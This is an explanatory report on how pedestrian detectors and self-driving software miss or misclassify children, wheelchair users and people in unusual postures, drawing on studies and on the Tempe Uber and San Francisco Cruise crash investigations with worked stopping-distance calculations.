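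Suppose the gap vanished in such a comparison. It would still matter on the road, where a child and an adult may stand at the same distance from the car. For a simple camera:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance

To a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an adult 1.7 metres tall appears 85 pixels high at 20 metres, and a child 1.1 metres tall appears 55 pixels high. The child reaches 85 pixels at about 13 metres. If a detector needed 85 pixels to recognise either of them, a car approaching at 50 km/h would be seven metres closer to the child when it recognised them, and would have about half a second less to brake.

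The published miss rates may understate the problem because Li and colleagues labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall. With the camera in this example, that includes adults up to 34 metres away but children only up to 22. A child 30 metres away is left out of the statistics, while an adult beside them is counted. Miss rates by distance would be more useful for writing a braking rule, and miss rates by box height would help an engineer find the cause.

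**Too few examples** of children in training pictures may also contribute. Children are only about 3% of the people whose age Li and colleagues labelled. If they are similarly rare in training pictures, a detector can do well in training while learning little about them. Brandão suggests that the best methods all did worse on children because they had adapted too closely to the appearance of adults. Six methods trained on one combination of datasets had an average gap of 10 points, more than twice the average for all 33. That suggests training data matters, though those methods may have shared other features.

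Two experiments on skin tone and ethnicity give indirect evidence about training data. Moussi and colleagues trained face detectors on pictures that left out one ethnic group at a time, and the disparity increased most when Black people were left out. Wilson and colleagues kept the same pictures but made errors on darker-skinned people count more during training. When those errors counted three times as much, the score at 75% overlap rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people, so the gap shrank only from 6.3 points to 5.1.

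Uneven training data doesn't always produce a detection gap. King's College London blamed the original skin-tone result on training collections with more light-skinned than dark-skinned people. Those collections were presumably just as uneven when the researchers revised their results, yet the revised results showed almost no average gap.

Developers could try the same weighting for children. It needs age labels but no new pictures, which helps because, as Brandão notes, collecting recognisable pictures of people in the street raises privacy problems and some countries may restrict photographing children. If children are harder to detect mainly because they are small, a camera with higher resolution or a narrower field of view would probably help more, since it captures a child in more pixels at the same distance.

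The detectors missed children 22 percentage points more often than adults even in daylight, so low light can't be the main cause. Better headlights or a night camera would help detect children and adults, but the daytime gap would remain.

Measuring more precisely how often detectors miss children will require many more images of people labelled as children. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite Fair-PED, a project that evaluates the fairness of pedestrian detectors with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase. If a model like CLIP assigned the age labels, researchers could test detectors on far more pictures, but its mistakes about who is a child would carry over into the miss rates.

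### The same child in several frames

A car's cameras record many frames per second, so if the detector misses a child in one frame, it may do no harm as long as it finds the child in the next. How much this helps depends on whether errors in different frames are independent.

Take the miss rates of Cascade R-CNN, 26.57% for children and 5.12% for adults. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of missing the same person five times in a row would be:

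children: 0.2657⁵ ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

adults: 0.0512⁵ ≈ 0.0000004, or 0.00004%

At the other extreme, whatever causes the detector to miss someone in the first frame persists through the other four, so the errors are fully correlated and the extra frames make no difference. Software may also require more than one detection before it acts, to avoid braking for a false positive. The table includes a case that requires three detections in five frames.

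| Case | Children missed | Adults missed |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 26.57% | 5.12% |
| Five independent frames, one detection needed | 0.13% | 0.00004% |
| Five independent frames, three detections needed | 12.1% | 0.12% |
| Five frames with fully correlated errors | 26.57% | 5.12% |

If frames are independent, the gap in percentage points nearly disappears, but the ratio grows. When one detection is enough, the system misses children several thousand times as often as adults, compared with five times as often in a single frame. When three detections are needed, it still misses about one in eight children.

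Real errors lie somewhere between the extremes. Half a second of video shows much the same child, in the same clothes, against much the same background. If the detector always misses 10% of children because of factors like these, and its other errors are independent, more frames can never bring the miss rate below 10%. But the child gets larger in the picture as the car approaches, so later frames are easier. Brandão mentions this as one reason why accident rates will probably differ from miss rates in single pictures. To measure the difference, researchers would have to follow individual children through video and record when the detector first finds each of them and how far away the car is then.

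### Lidar, private data and crash records

None of these studies tested a complete production car. Jie Zhang, who worked on the 2023 paper, argued in the press release that the results still apply to such cars. Manufacturers don't publish the details of their software, Zhang said, but they usually build on the same open-source systems. That is a reasonable guess about a detector's general design but much weaker evidence about its miss rates, because a company can train the same design on its own, far larger collection of pictures. The revision of the paper also showed how much the results for two detectors could change under the same names.

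The Argument makes the opposite case for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar and radar, and according to the article, lidar and radar are obviously unaffected by race. Lidar also helps at night because it supplies its own light. The article accepts that children will still be harder to detect because they take up less space. A child of 1.1 metres with the same proportions as an adult of 1.7 metres has about 42% of the adult's visible area, and would return roughly that share of the laser points at the same distance. Brandão also warned that a lidar detector can learn from unbalanced data, just as a camera detector can. The lidar argument is therefore much stronger for skin tone than for children, and it doesn't apply to Teslas, which rely on cameras alone.

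Crash records reflect how the whole car performs, including its speed, caution and brakes. According to Waymo figures reported in The Argument, its cars have had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which the article puts at 240 to 250 million miles. The article adds that the comparison probably favors Waymo slightly, because its cars have done little highway driving and mostly replace taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who crash less than the average driver. Even allowing generously for this, a reduction that large is strong evidence that the cars protect pedestrians better than human drivers do.

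The figure doesn't separate children from adults. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians, ten of them children, over the distance in which driverless cars injured eight. The overall reduction is 92%, but if all eight were children, the reduction for children would be only 20%. No evidence supports this extreme case, but the overall figure can't exclude it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, divides the crashes from Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles into eleven types. Dividing the pedestrian injuries by age as well would test this directly, although the numbers would be small.

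The Argument points out that human drivers also find children harder to see than adults. A driverless car could fail to detect children more often than adults and still hit fewer children than a human driver would. The comparison with human drivers matters most to a parent or regulator deciding whether to allow the cars on a street. Engineers can use the gap in miss rates between children and adults to see where the car's protection is still weakest, and they could measure it from their own recordings without waiting for anyone to be hurt.

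## Detection of wheelchair users and people in unusual postures

A child has roughly the outline of a small adult, but a wheelchair user is lower and wider than someone on foot and sits partly behind the frame of the chair, with its wheels where most people in training pictures have legs. People who lean on walking frames, crouch or lie on the ground also differ from the upright figures in most of those pictures. A detector may miss them even when a dataset labels them as pedestrians, which nuScenes does not do for people in its void classes.

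Low height alone can exclude wheelchair users and people lying down from detection studies. In the example camera from the comparison of children and adults, a wheelchair user 1.3 metres high appears 65 pixels high at 20 metres, compared with 85 for a standing adult. A person lying across the road, 0.3 metres high, appears only 15 pixels high. Li and colleagues left out anyone under 50 pixels, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues left out anyone under 60. Someone lying in the road would have to be within six metres of the camera to be counted in the first study and within five in the second, which is too close for a car travelling at 50 km/h to stop.

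The way annotators draw boxes can also produce apparent misses. Suppose a helper is pushing someone in a wheelchair and the camera sees them from the side. The pair fill a box 1.6 metres wide and 1.7 high, the helper alone fills 0.5 by 1.7, and the seated person with the chair fills 0.9 by 1.3. If the detector draws one box around the pair, but the labels have a separate box for each person, the overlaps are:

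helper: 0.85 ÷ 2.72 = 31%

seated person: 1.17 ÷ 2.72 = 43%

Both are below 50%, so the evaluation records two missed people and a false positive, although a car would have braked for the box.

Driving datasets such as nuScenes contain few wheelchair users. *Mobility Aid*, a dataset of 17,079 images filmed in a hospital, was made to include them. *An In-Depth Analysis of Data Reduction Methods for Sustainable Deep Learning* (2024) gives its counts for each class. About one in five of the labelled people in the training images is a wheelchair user, and others use crutches or walking frames or push a wheelchair. A hospital robot can learn to recognise these people from such data, but hospital corridors lack the traffic, rain and parked cars that a driving system encounters.

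### Simulated and real streets in X-World

For *X-World*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) built 28 models of wheelchairs and canes and attached them to pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. They produced 72,000 images containing 224,951 pedestrians, of whom 18,803 use wheelchairs and 25,575 are visually impaired people with canes. For comparison with real streets, they also took 383 images from internet videos, containing 1,494 pedestrians, of whom 264 use wheelchairs.

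X-World tested Mask R-CNN, which outlines each object pixel by pixel. Some versions were trained only on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, or on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. Others were trained further on X-World's images. The scores are average precision.

| Training data | Test images | Other pedestrians | Wheelchair users | Cane users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
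| COCO | simulated | 30.2 | 8.9 | 36.0 |
| Cityscapes | simulated | 19.4 | 1.2 | 24.4 |
| COCO and simulated X-World | simulated | 62.8 | 31.3 | 47.4 |
| COCO | real | 48.8 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
| Cityscapes | real | 35.7 | 4.5 | 53.0 |
| COCO, simulated and real X-World | real | 38.5 | 30.3 | 55.7 |

Wheelchair users have the lowest score in every row. The high scores for cane users in real images are probably due in part to the videos, which mostly show them alone and in the middle of the picture.

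Average precision falls when the model draws a poor outline as well as when it misses someone, so a score of 8.9 doesn't mean that the model found 9% of wheelchair users. Wheelchairs make outlining harder because they cover parts of the body. A model trained on Cityscapes may also be more likely to include the chair in the person's outline than one trained on COCO, because Cityscapes includes a pedestrian's bag in the outline and COCO doesn't. Zhang and colleagues show examples of complete misses but don't report a miss rate.

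The models also confused wheelchairs with two-wheeled vehicles, and sometimes labelled a cyclist as a wheelchair user. The effect of such an error on a protective rule depends on the label assigned. Autoware's road-user stop, for example, ignores motorcycles by default.

Training on simulated wheelchair users more than tripled the detection score for them in simulation, but the improvement didn't carry over well to real streets. A model trained on COCO scored 22.5 for real wheelchair users, and its score fell to 5.1 after further training on only the simulated images. Adding a few hundred real photographs to the training images raised the score to 30.3. The score for other pedestrians fell, perhaps because the retrained model had to tell eight kinds of object apart instead of two.

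### A car park in Montréal

A newer experiment seems to contradict X-World. For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a university car park, from a camera on a four-metre pole. They labelled more than 28,000 images with nine categories of people and trained seven detectors on some of those images. Wheelchair users were among the easiest to detect. These are the scores of the three best detectors when a predicted box must overlap the labelled box by at least 50% to count as correct.

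| Category | Faster R-CNN | Deformable DETR | YOLOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian without an aid | 61.3 | 62.3 | 66.2 |
| Cane user | 16.6 | 26.0 | 16.2 |
| Person walking with a walker | 71.6 | 33.1 | 46.9 |
| Person resting with a walker | 77.7 | 73.1 | 79.5 |
| Person alone in a wheelchair | 86.4 | 87.7 | 88.9 |
| Person whom someone else is pushing | 97.3 | 93.3 | 97.6 |
| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 61.3 | 55.8 | 39.5 |

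The difference is most likely due to training. These detectors learned from thousands of pictures of wheelchair users, and a large object with two big wheels is distinctive once a detector has seen enough examples. This suggests that the poor results in X-World don't come from a permanent difficulty in detecting the shape.

But the test was easy. All the recordings come from one car park on one day, with only three wheelchairs, and some test frames come from a video that also supplied training frames. A detector could therefore score well by learning to recognize those three chairs. The people in the wheelchairs were graduate students who don't use them in daily life, so they may sit and move differently from people who do.

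The low score for cane users also needs careful interpretation. Liu and colleagues found that the detectors often confused them with pedestrians without an aid, since a cane is thin and hard to see. As with children labelled as adults, this error makes no difference to a braking rule, but it would matter for a rule that gives some people extra help. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) sets out such a rule for traffic lights. The light stays green for up to six seconds longer when someone with a wheelchair, crutches, a rollator or a walking stick is crossing, and up to eight seconds longer, with louder audible guidance, for a person with a visual impairment. If the detector misses a walking stick, its owner loses up to six seconds, enough time to walk nearly five metres at 0.8 metres per second.

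Tracking was weaker than detection. One test video contained 35 labelled identities, and the best combination of detector and tracker split them into 451. Software that predicted paths from these tracks would repeatedly lose its record of a slow-moving person's speed.

### The variety of wheelchairs

Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) collected 467 photographs of wheelchairs for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*. The photographs show that three wheelchairs can cover only a small part of the range of designs. The 354 manual and 113 powered chairs include sports chairs whose wheels slope inwards at the top, transport chairs with small wheels that only a helper can push, wide heavy-duty frames, and seats that tilt or recline. Bags and accessories often hide parts of the chair. The researchers removed 116 candidate pictures that showed children,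 so the collection includes none.

The researchers wanted to know whether an automated taxi could identify the type of wheelchair approaching and prepare for its user to board. The best of their four models, trained on separate pictures, correctly classified the wheelchair as manual or powered in 92% of the test photographs. Answering "manual" every time would have scored 76%. All four models were less accurate on powered chairs. Every photograph was already known to contain a wheelchair, so the test doesn't measure how often a car would fail to detect a wheelchair user in traffic.

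Models are worse at detecting wheelchair users whose chairs have unfamiliar designs. When Zhang and colleagues tested a model on simulated mobility aids that had not appeared in its training images, its score for wheelchair users fell from about 38 to between 26 and 30. A developer who adds wheelchair users to a training set therefore needs to include many kinds of chair, and should reserve some designs for testing. Mobility scooters need their own examples. Neither X-World nor *PMMA* has a category for them, so a good result on either would not show how well a model detects scooter users.

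Reporting misses by how much of the person is hidden would also help, but annotators must first agree on that. When two people labelled the same 102 photographs for Ahmed and colleagues, they agreed perfectly on whether someone was sitting in the chair, but their agreement on how much of it was hidden was hardly better than chance.

### Legs, elbows and side views

Posture affects detection even among people without mobility aids. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed from cars in 31 European cities. The dataset marks 17 points on each body, such as knees, wrists and ears, and records which are hidden. The researchers worked out each person's posture automatically from these points. For example, they counted legs as parallel if both knees were bent by no more than 12 degrees and the legs were close together.

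The approximate miss rates below are calculated from the published gaps between groups, each group's share of the pedestrians, and the average miss rate of 22.47%. All the miss rates and gaps are for a confidence threshold of 0.25.

| Posture or view | Share of pedestrians | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legs parallel | 38.9% | 26.6% |
| Legs apart or a knee bent | 61.1% | 19.8% |
| Elbows straight, or bent by less than 90° | 74.7% | 23.7% |
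| An elbow bent by 90° or more | 25.3% | 18.8% |
| Facing the car | 38.6% | 22.5% |
| Side view | 31.3% | 25.5% |
| Seen from behind | 30.1% | 19.2% |

The gaps for legs and elbows went in the same direction for all eight detectors. They also remained when the researchers kept only people more than 110 pixels tall, so distance doesn't explain them. Rarity doesn't explain the elbow result either, because detectors missed people with straight elbows more often even though straight elbows are three times as common. A person standing with legs together and arms down makes a narrow vertical shape, which may be harder for detectors to distinguish from posts and other street clutter, but the researchers didn't test this.

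**Side views** matter because a pedestrian crossing in front of a car usually has one side turned towards it. Someone walking along the pavement shows the camera their front or back, and is less likely to be in the car's path. On average, the detectors did worst on side views, where a miss is most dangerous. But the two general-purpose detectors, both versions of YOLOv12, missed people seen from the side and from the front about equally often at this threshold.

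A person crossing the road also tends to have their legs apart, which makes them easier to detect. The study reports the effects of leg position and direction separately, so it's unclear how they combine. Parallel legs are more typical of someone waiting at the kerb, where late detection leaves the car less time to prepare before they step out.

Hidden joints had a much larger effect than posture. The miss rate was 21.1 points higher on average when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, compared with 12.2 points for wrists, elbows and shoulders and 4.7 for eyes, ears and the nose. A person behind a parked car usually has ankles, knees and hips hidden at once, so these figures can't be added together or attributed to any one joint.

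A hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by 6.4 percentage points for Cascade R-CNN but by 32.9 points for the larger YOLOv12 model. Extra training on street pictures narrowed the smaller YOLOv12 model's gap between people with hidden and visible left ankles from 32.7 to 20.9 points. But that model's overall miss rate at the same threshold rose from 19.8% to 22.9%, so the gap narrowed partly because the model missed more people whose left ankle was visible.

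The study has no wheelchair group, so these numbers do not show how well detectors find wheelchair users. Because their knees are bent, its categories would group wheelchair users with people walking, whom detectors found more often, even though the chair often hides part of their legs. The results do suggest that detectors depend heavily on seeing legs, which is a good reason to test them on wheelchair users directly. People lying on the ground also need a separate test, with no minimum height in pixels.

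### A wheelchair moving backwards

In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (2017), Jutta Treviranus, a professor at OCAD University in Toronto, described a friend with cerebral palsy who pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet. He travels faster than most people walk, looks over his shoulder, and doesn't keep to a straight line. At crossings, well-meaning strangers may turn his chair round and push him back onto the pavement. Treviranus warned that automated vehicles would also misinterpret his movements if their developers discarded unusual cases as noise. The article reports no tests of vehicle software.

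Treviranus described the test in an October 2018 essay, *Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter Is Not Better*. *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) quotes the passage. Treviranus showed footage of the friend, a woman in this account, to several models designed to guide autonomous vehicles, and "they all chose to run her over". Someone explained that these were immature models that couldn't yet recognise people in wheelchairs. When Treviranus later tested the smarter versions, "they ran her over with greater confidence".

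As quoted, the account omits the model, the company, the number of clips, what output counted as running someone over, and how the software measured confidence. It also has no comparison with the same person wheeling forwards, or with someone walking through the same scene, so a reader can't tell whether moving backwards made the difference. The story shows that this kind of failure was plausible enough to deserve a proper test, but it can't show how common the failure was in 2018, let alone how a car would behave now.

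Treviranus presumed that the improved models predicted wheelchairs would go in the opposite direction. If that's right, the early models failed to recognise the person, and the later ones recognised a wheelchair but predicted the wrong path. If the friend moves at 1.5 metres per second and the software predicts the same speed in the opposite direction, the prediction is off by six metres after two seconds. A tracker that estimates direction from past positions, as Autoware's does, should predict the right direction after a few frames, so Treviranus's explanation is most plausible if the software relied on how wheelchairs look or usually move.

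Retellings can lose the distinction between recognition and prediction. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, by the American disability-rights group DREDF, presents the story as anecdotal evidence, but describes one model that both failed to recognise the friend as a person and indicated that the vehicle should proceed. The difference matters to an engineer because more labelled pictures of wheelchairs might fix the recognition without improving the prediction.

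Whittaker and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that no amount of additional data can solve the problem because it only reinforces the norm. The X-World results support this only in part. More training data raised the score for wheelchair users in simulation from 8.9 to 31.3, but it raised the score for other pedestrians more, so the gap grew from 21.3 points to 31.5. The content of the added data matters more than the amount. More footage of people wheeling forwards might well make a model worse at predicting someone who moves backwards, while footage of people moving backwards would probably make it better.

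University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average*, an article from Treviranus's research centre, objects that checks on AI dismiss harms to unusual people as statistically insignificant or "merely anecdotal". If only a handful of people in a city move the way Treviranus's friend does, ordinary driving data will never contain enough of them to calculate a reliable miss rate. Researchers could instead film volunteers wheeling forwards and backwards over the same crossing, and compare how often the software detects them in each direction and where it predicts they will go.

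### A delivery robot on the kerb ramp

In October 2019, a pavement delivery robot made by Starship Technologies blocked the way of Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair. The opening of Ackerman's account, carried by RealClearPolicy as *My Fight With a Sidewalk Robot* (2019), describes knee-high, four-wheeled robots that had recently begun to travel without a human handler. According to a longer extract from NCDJ, an American centre on disability and journalism, the robot stayed motionless on the ramp on the far side of a four-lane street as the walk signal ended. Ackerman was still in the road when the traffic light turned green, and had to squeeze past the robot onto the pavement.

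Zhang and colleagues cite the incident as a reason to build better perception for people with disabilities, and note that Starship paused the service within days of launching it. But nothing in Ackerman's account indicates that the robot failed to detect the wheelchair. The robot may have missed it, or may have detected a person nearby and stayed still, as many protective rules require, and an onlooker could not have told which.

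If the robot failed to detect Ackerman, the remedy would be better training data or another sensor. If it detected a person and stopped, better detection would not have helped, because the robot endangered her by standing still. The rule would need to require the robot to move off the ramp. According to Zhang and colleagues, the robots routinely waited on kerb ramps before crossing, which suggests that the problem was the rule and the choice of waiting place. A ban on waiting there would have kept the ramp free even if the robot could not recognise a wheelchair.

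One encounter can't show how often such robots obstruct wheelchair or scooter users. To count the two kinds of failure separately, an operator would have to log the robot's detections and movements, then check after each complaint whether the software had recorded a person at the kerb.

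## Classification over time in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes

Emily Ackerman could not check what the delivery robot's software had recorded about her. But investigators have published much of that kind of record for two crashes in which self-driving cars hit pedestrians, in Tempe, Arizona, and San Francisco, including how the software classified the pedestrian at each moment. Both cars detected the pedestrian several seconds before hitting her, but their software then failed by changing her label or losing track of her.

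### The last 5.6 seconds before the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in self-driving mode hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. She died at the scene. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB worked from data that Uber supplied, including a playback of what the sensors had detected.

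Uber's software put every object it detected into one of four classes. It then predicted the object's path from the object's tracking history and a "goal", the movement typical of its class.

| Class | Goal |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Normally to follow its lane in the direction of traffic |
| Bicyclist | The same, if in a traffic lane |
| Pedestrian | None away from a crosswalk, though the software could predict a crossing from the person's speed if the label stayed the same |
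| Other | None; the software treated the object as standing still |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes two design choices that made a change of class dangerous. When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history and predicted its path as if the object had just appeared. The software also did not treat objects classed as "other" as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path.

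Someone pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
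| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, the system always predicted that she would stay out of the car's path. It expected her to travel alongside the car when it classified her as a vehicle in the left lane, and to stay still there while the car passed when it classified her as a stationary object. But she was walking across the road from left to right. Based on the lane widths, she covered about nine metres in 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 metres per second.

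The software repeatedly lost the evidence of this movement. The radar detected her first and estimated her speed. When the lidar detected an unknown object 0.4 seconds later, the software treated it as new and had no speed for it. At 1.5 seconds, the software assumed she was standing still and so planned to steer past her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

Keeping the tracking history might not have been enough. The software classified the pedestrian as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, and she moved more than 1.5 metres sideways in that time. It had a tracking history for most of that period but still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal assigned to bicycles probably outweighed one second of sideways movement, though the NTSB notes that the prediction also depended on factors it doesn't list.

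### One second without braking

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had limited how hard it could brake. Deceleration could not exceed 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the car would take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².

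If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and held back its braking for one second. Uber called this **action suppression** and used it to avoid violent braking for false alarms. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator in the driver's seat could also take over, but the software gave no alert when action suppression began.

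After that one second had passed, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

A car that needs to brake harder than permitted will normally need to brake even harder a second later, because it is closer to the person. The car could therefore brake hard after action suppression only if the situation had changed, for example because the person had moved away. In Tempe, the deceleration needed to stop in time rose during that second from about 8.4 m/s² to about 46 m/s², roughly five times what the car could achieve.

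The basic formula for stopping distance is:

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was travelling at 19.9 metres per second (72 km/h). It needed about 28 metres to stop at full permitted braking (19.9² ÷ (2 × 7)). The table compares this stopping distance with the distance remaining, calculated from the recorded speeds. The third row allows for the jerk limit.

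| | 2.6 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the point of impact | 50 m | 22 m |
| Stopping distance at 7 m/s² from the start | 28 m | 27 m |
| Stopping distance if deceleration builds up at 5 m/s³ | 42 m | 40 m |
| Stopping distance at the car's physical limit of 9 m/s² | 22 m | 21 m |

When the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, the car could still have stopped about eight metres short of her within Uber's limits. The last chance to stop in time within those limits came about 2.2 seconds before the impact, so a correct prediction at any point in the first 3.4 seconds after detection would have been enough to avoid hitting her.

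At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time at the permitted braking rate. Full braking might just have been enough, but only if it had started instantly.

Braking at that point could still have made the crash less severe. If the car had decelerated at 7 m/s² from the start, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h instead of 63. With the jerk limit, the impact speed would have been about 56 km/h, so removing action suppression without raising that limit would have reduced the speed only slightly. The car slowed from 72 to 63 km/h before the impact, mainly because it was preparing for a right turn.

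### The operator and Uber's safety practices

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

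The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, poor supervision of operators, and a lack of measures against the inattention that develops when people monitor a machine that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The other contributing factors the NTSB listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

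The classification failure relates to Uber's risk assessment. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to deal with people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber therefore knew that people did this, but its software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving, because Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its automatic braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. But when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, recreated the crash with a dummy pushing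 a bicycle, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

Uber's systems detected the pedestrian in Tempe when she was about 107 metres away, but many accounts reduce the crash to a single failure. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018), published about two months after the crash, describes the systems as "unable to detect the pedestrian". The paper's experiments used dashcam footage in which she appears only about two seconds before the impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found that visibility was much better than the footage suggests.

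*The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarises the NTSB's findings as if the main causes were misclassification and software that did not allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) attributes the failure to brake to disabled emergency braking. These faults were real, but the car could have braked before any emergency if the software had predicted the pedestrian's path correctly. The operator could also probably have prevented the crash, despite the wrong labels, if she had been watching the road.

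The NTSB does not assign legal blame. *What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of responsibility for automated systems, reports that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family out of court.

### Uber's changes to the software

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a short loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 40 km/h and with two operators in each car. By then it had changed the software in several ways:

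- It kept an object's tracking history when the class changed.
- It could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer suppressed braking for a second, and it braked even when that could only reduce the severity of a crash.
- It could increase deceleration by up to 20 m/s³, four times the previous limit.
- It left Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking switched on.

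The higher jerk limit makes late braking much more effective. If the deceleration limit stayed at 7 m/s², a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before the Tempe impact would have hit Herzberg at about 37 km/h, compared with 56 km/h under the old jerk limit.

Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the company, the new version correctly classified her as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the impact. It predicted that she would cross and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, which would have prevented the crash.

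Uber ran this simulation itself, using software that contained other changes. The software also labelled the pedestrian correctly, so the result can't show whether keeping the tracking history would have been enough while the label was still wrong. Uber could have tested this by replaying the crash with the original sequence of labels and changing only the treatment of tracking history.

### A correctly labelled pedestrian in San Francisco

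Keeping the history across label changes helps only while the tracker can still follow the person. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi had correctly labelled a woman as a pedestrian for more than half a minute before it lost track of her. A Nissan with a human driver had hit her in the next lane and thrown her in front of the taxi. The taxi ran over her, stopped briefly, then dragged her about six metres. She was injured but survived (Carrier Management, 2024).

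Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had informed the authorities, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash itself. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the public version of its analysis has many redactions. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from both reports. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), he advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. The findings that reflect badly on the company are therefore the easiest to trust. Times in the table are relative to the taxi's impact with the pedestrian.

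| Time | Classification and tracking | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 38.3 s before | Pedestrian; tracking begins | The taxi approaches a red light |
| 7.9 to 5.3 s before | Pedestrian; tracked | She enters the crosswalk and crosses the taxi's lane |
| 2.9 s before | Pedestrian; tracked | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| 2.0 s before | Track dropped; intermittent from here on | The taxi continues at about 28 km/h |
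| 0.78 s before | Intermittent | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| 0.3 s before | Last correct label | The taxi has not yet braked |
| 0.25 s before | Occupied space ahead | The software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | Inaccurate track | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.83 s after | No label or track | After a momentary stop, the taxi moves off |
| 8.8 s after | No label or track | The taxi comes to its final stop |

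The label was correct during the 2.6 seconds she spent walking across the taxi's lane, but the taxi more than doubled its speed in that time. The software had predicted that she would be gone before the taxi arrived. Koopman points out that California's rules require drivers to slow down when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A better detector would not have changed the taxi's behaviour at this point, because the software had already recognised her.

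By 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's predictions for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them. But when planning the taxi's path, the software checked only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way. It did not account for the Nissan hitting the woman, or for the possibility that this would throw her into the taxi's lane.

The tracker then had a much harder task than Uber's in Tempe. The Nissan carried the pedestrian on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds before she fell in front of the taxi. According to Koopman, some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect a system to track someone through this. That is a fair defence of the tracker but a weaker one of the decision to keep going, because the taxi's camera had recorded the collision in the next lane. Exponent accepts that some human drivers would have braked or steered away in response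 to the collision.

Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided her if it had started braking when she landed in its lane, at which point it was about 6.5 metres from the point of impact. The software sent its braking command 0.53 seconds later, after the taxi had covered more than four of those metres. According to Exponent, a human driver would typically have been slower, taking at least 1.1 seconds to respond.

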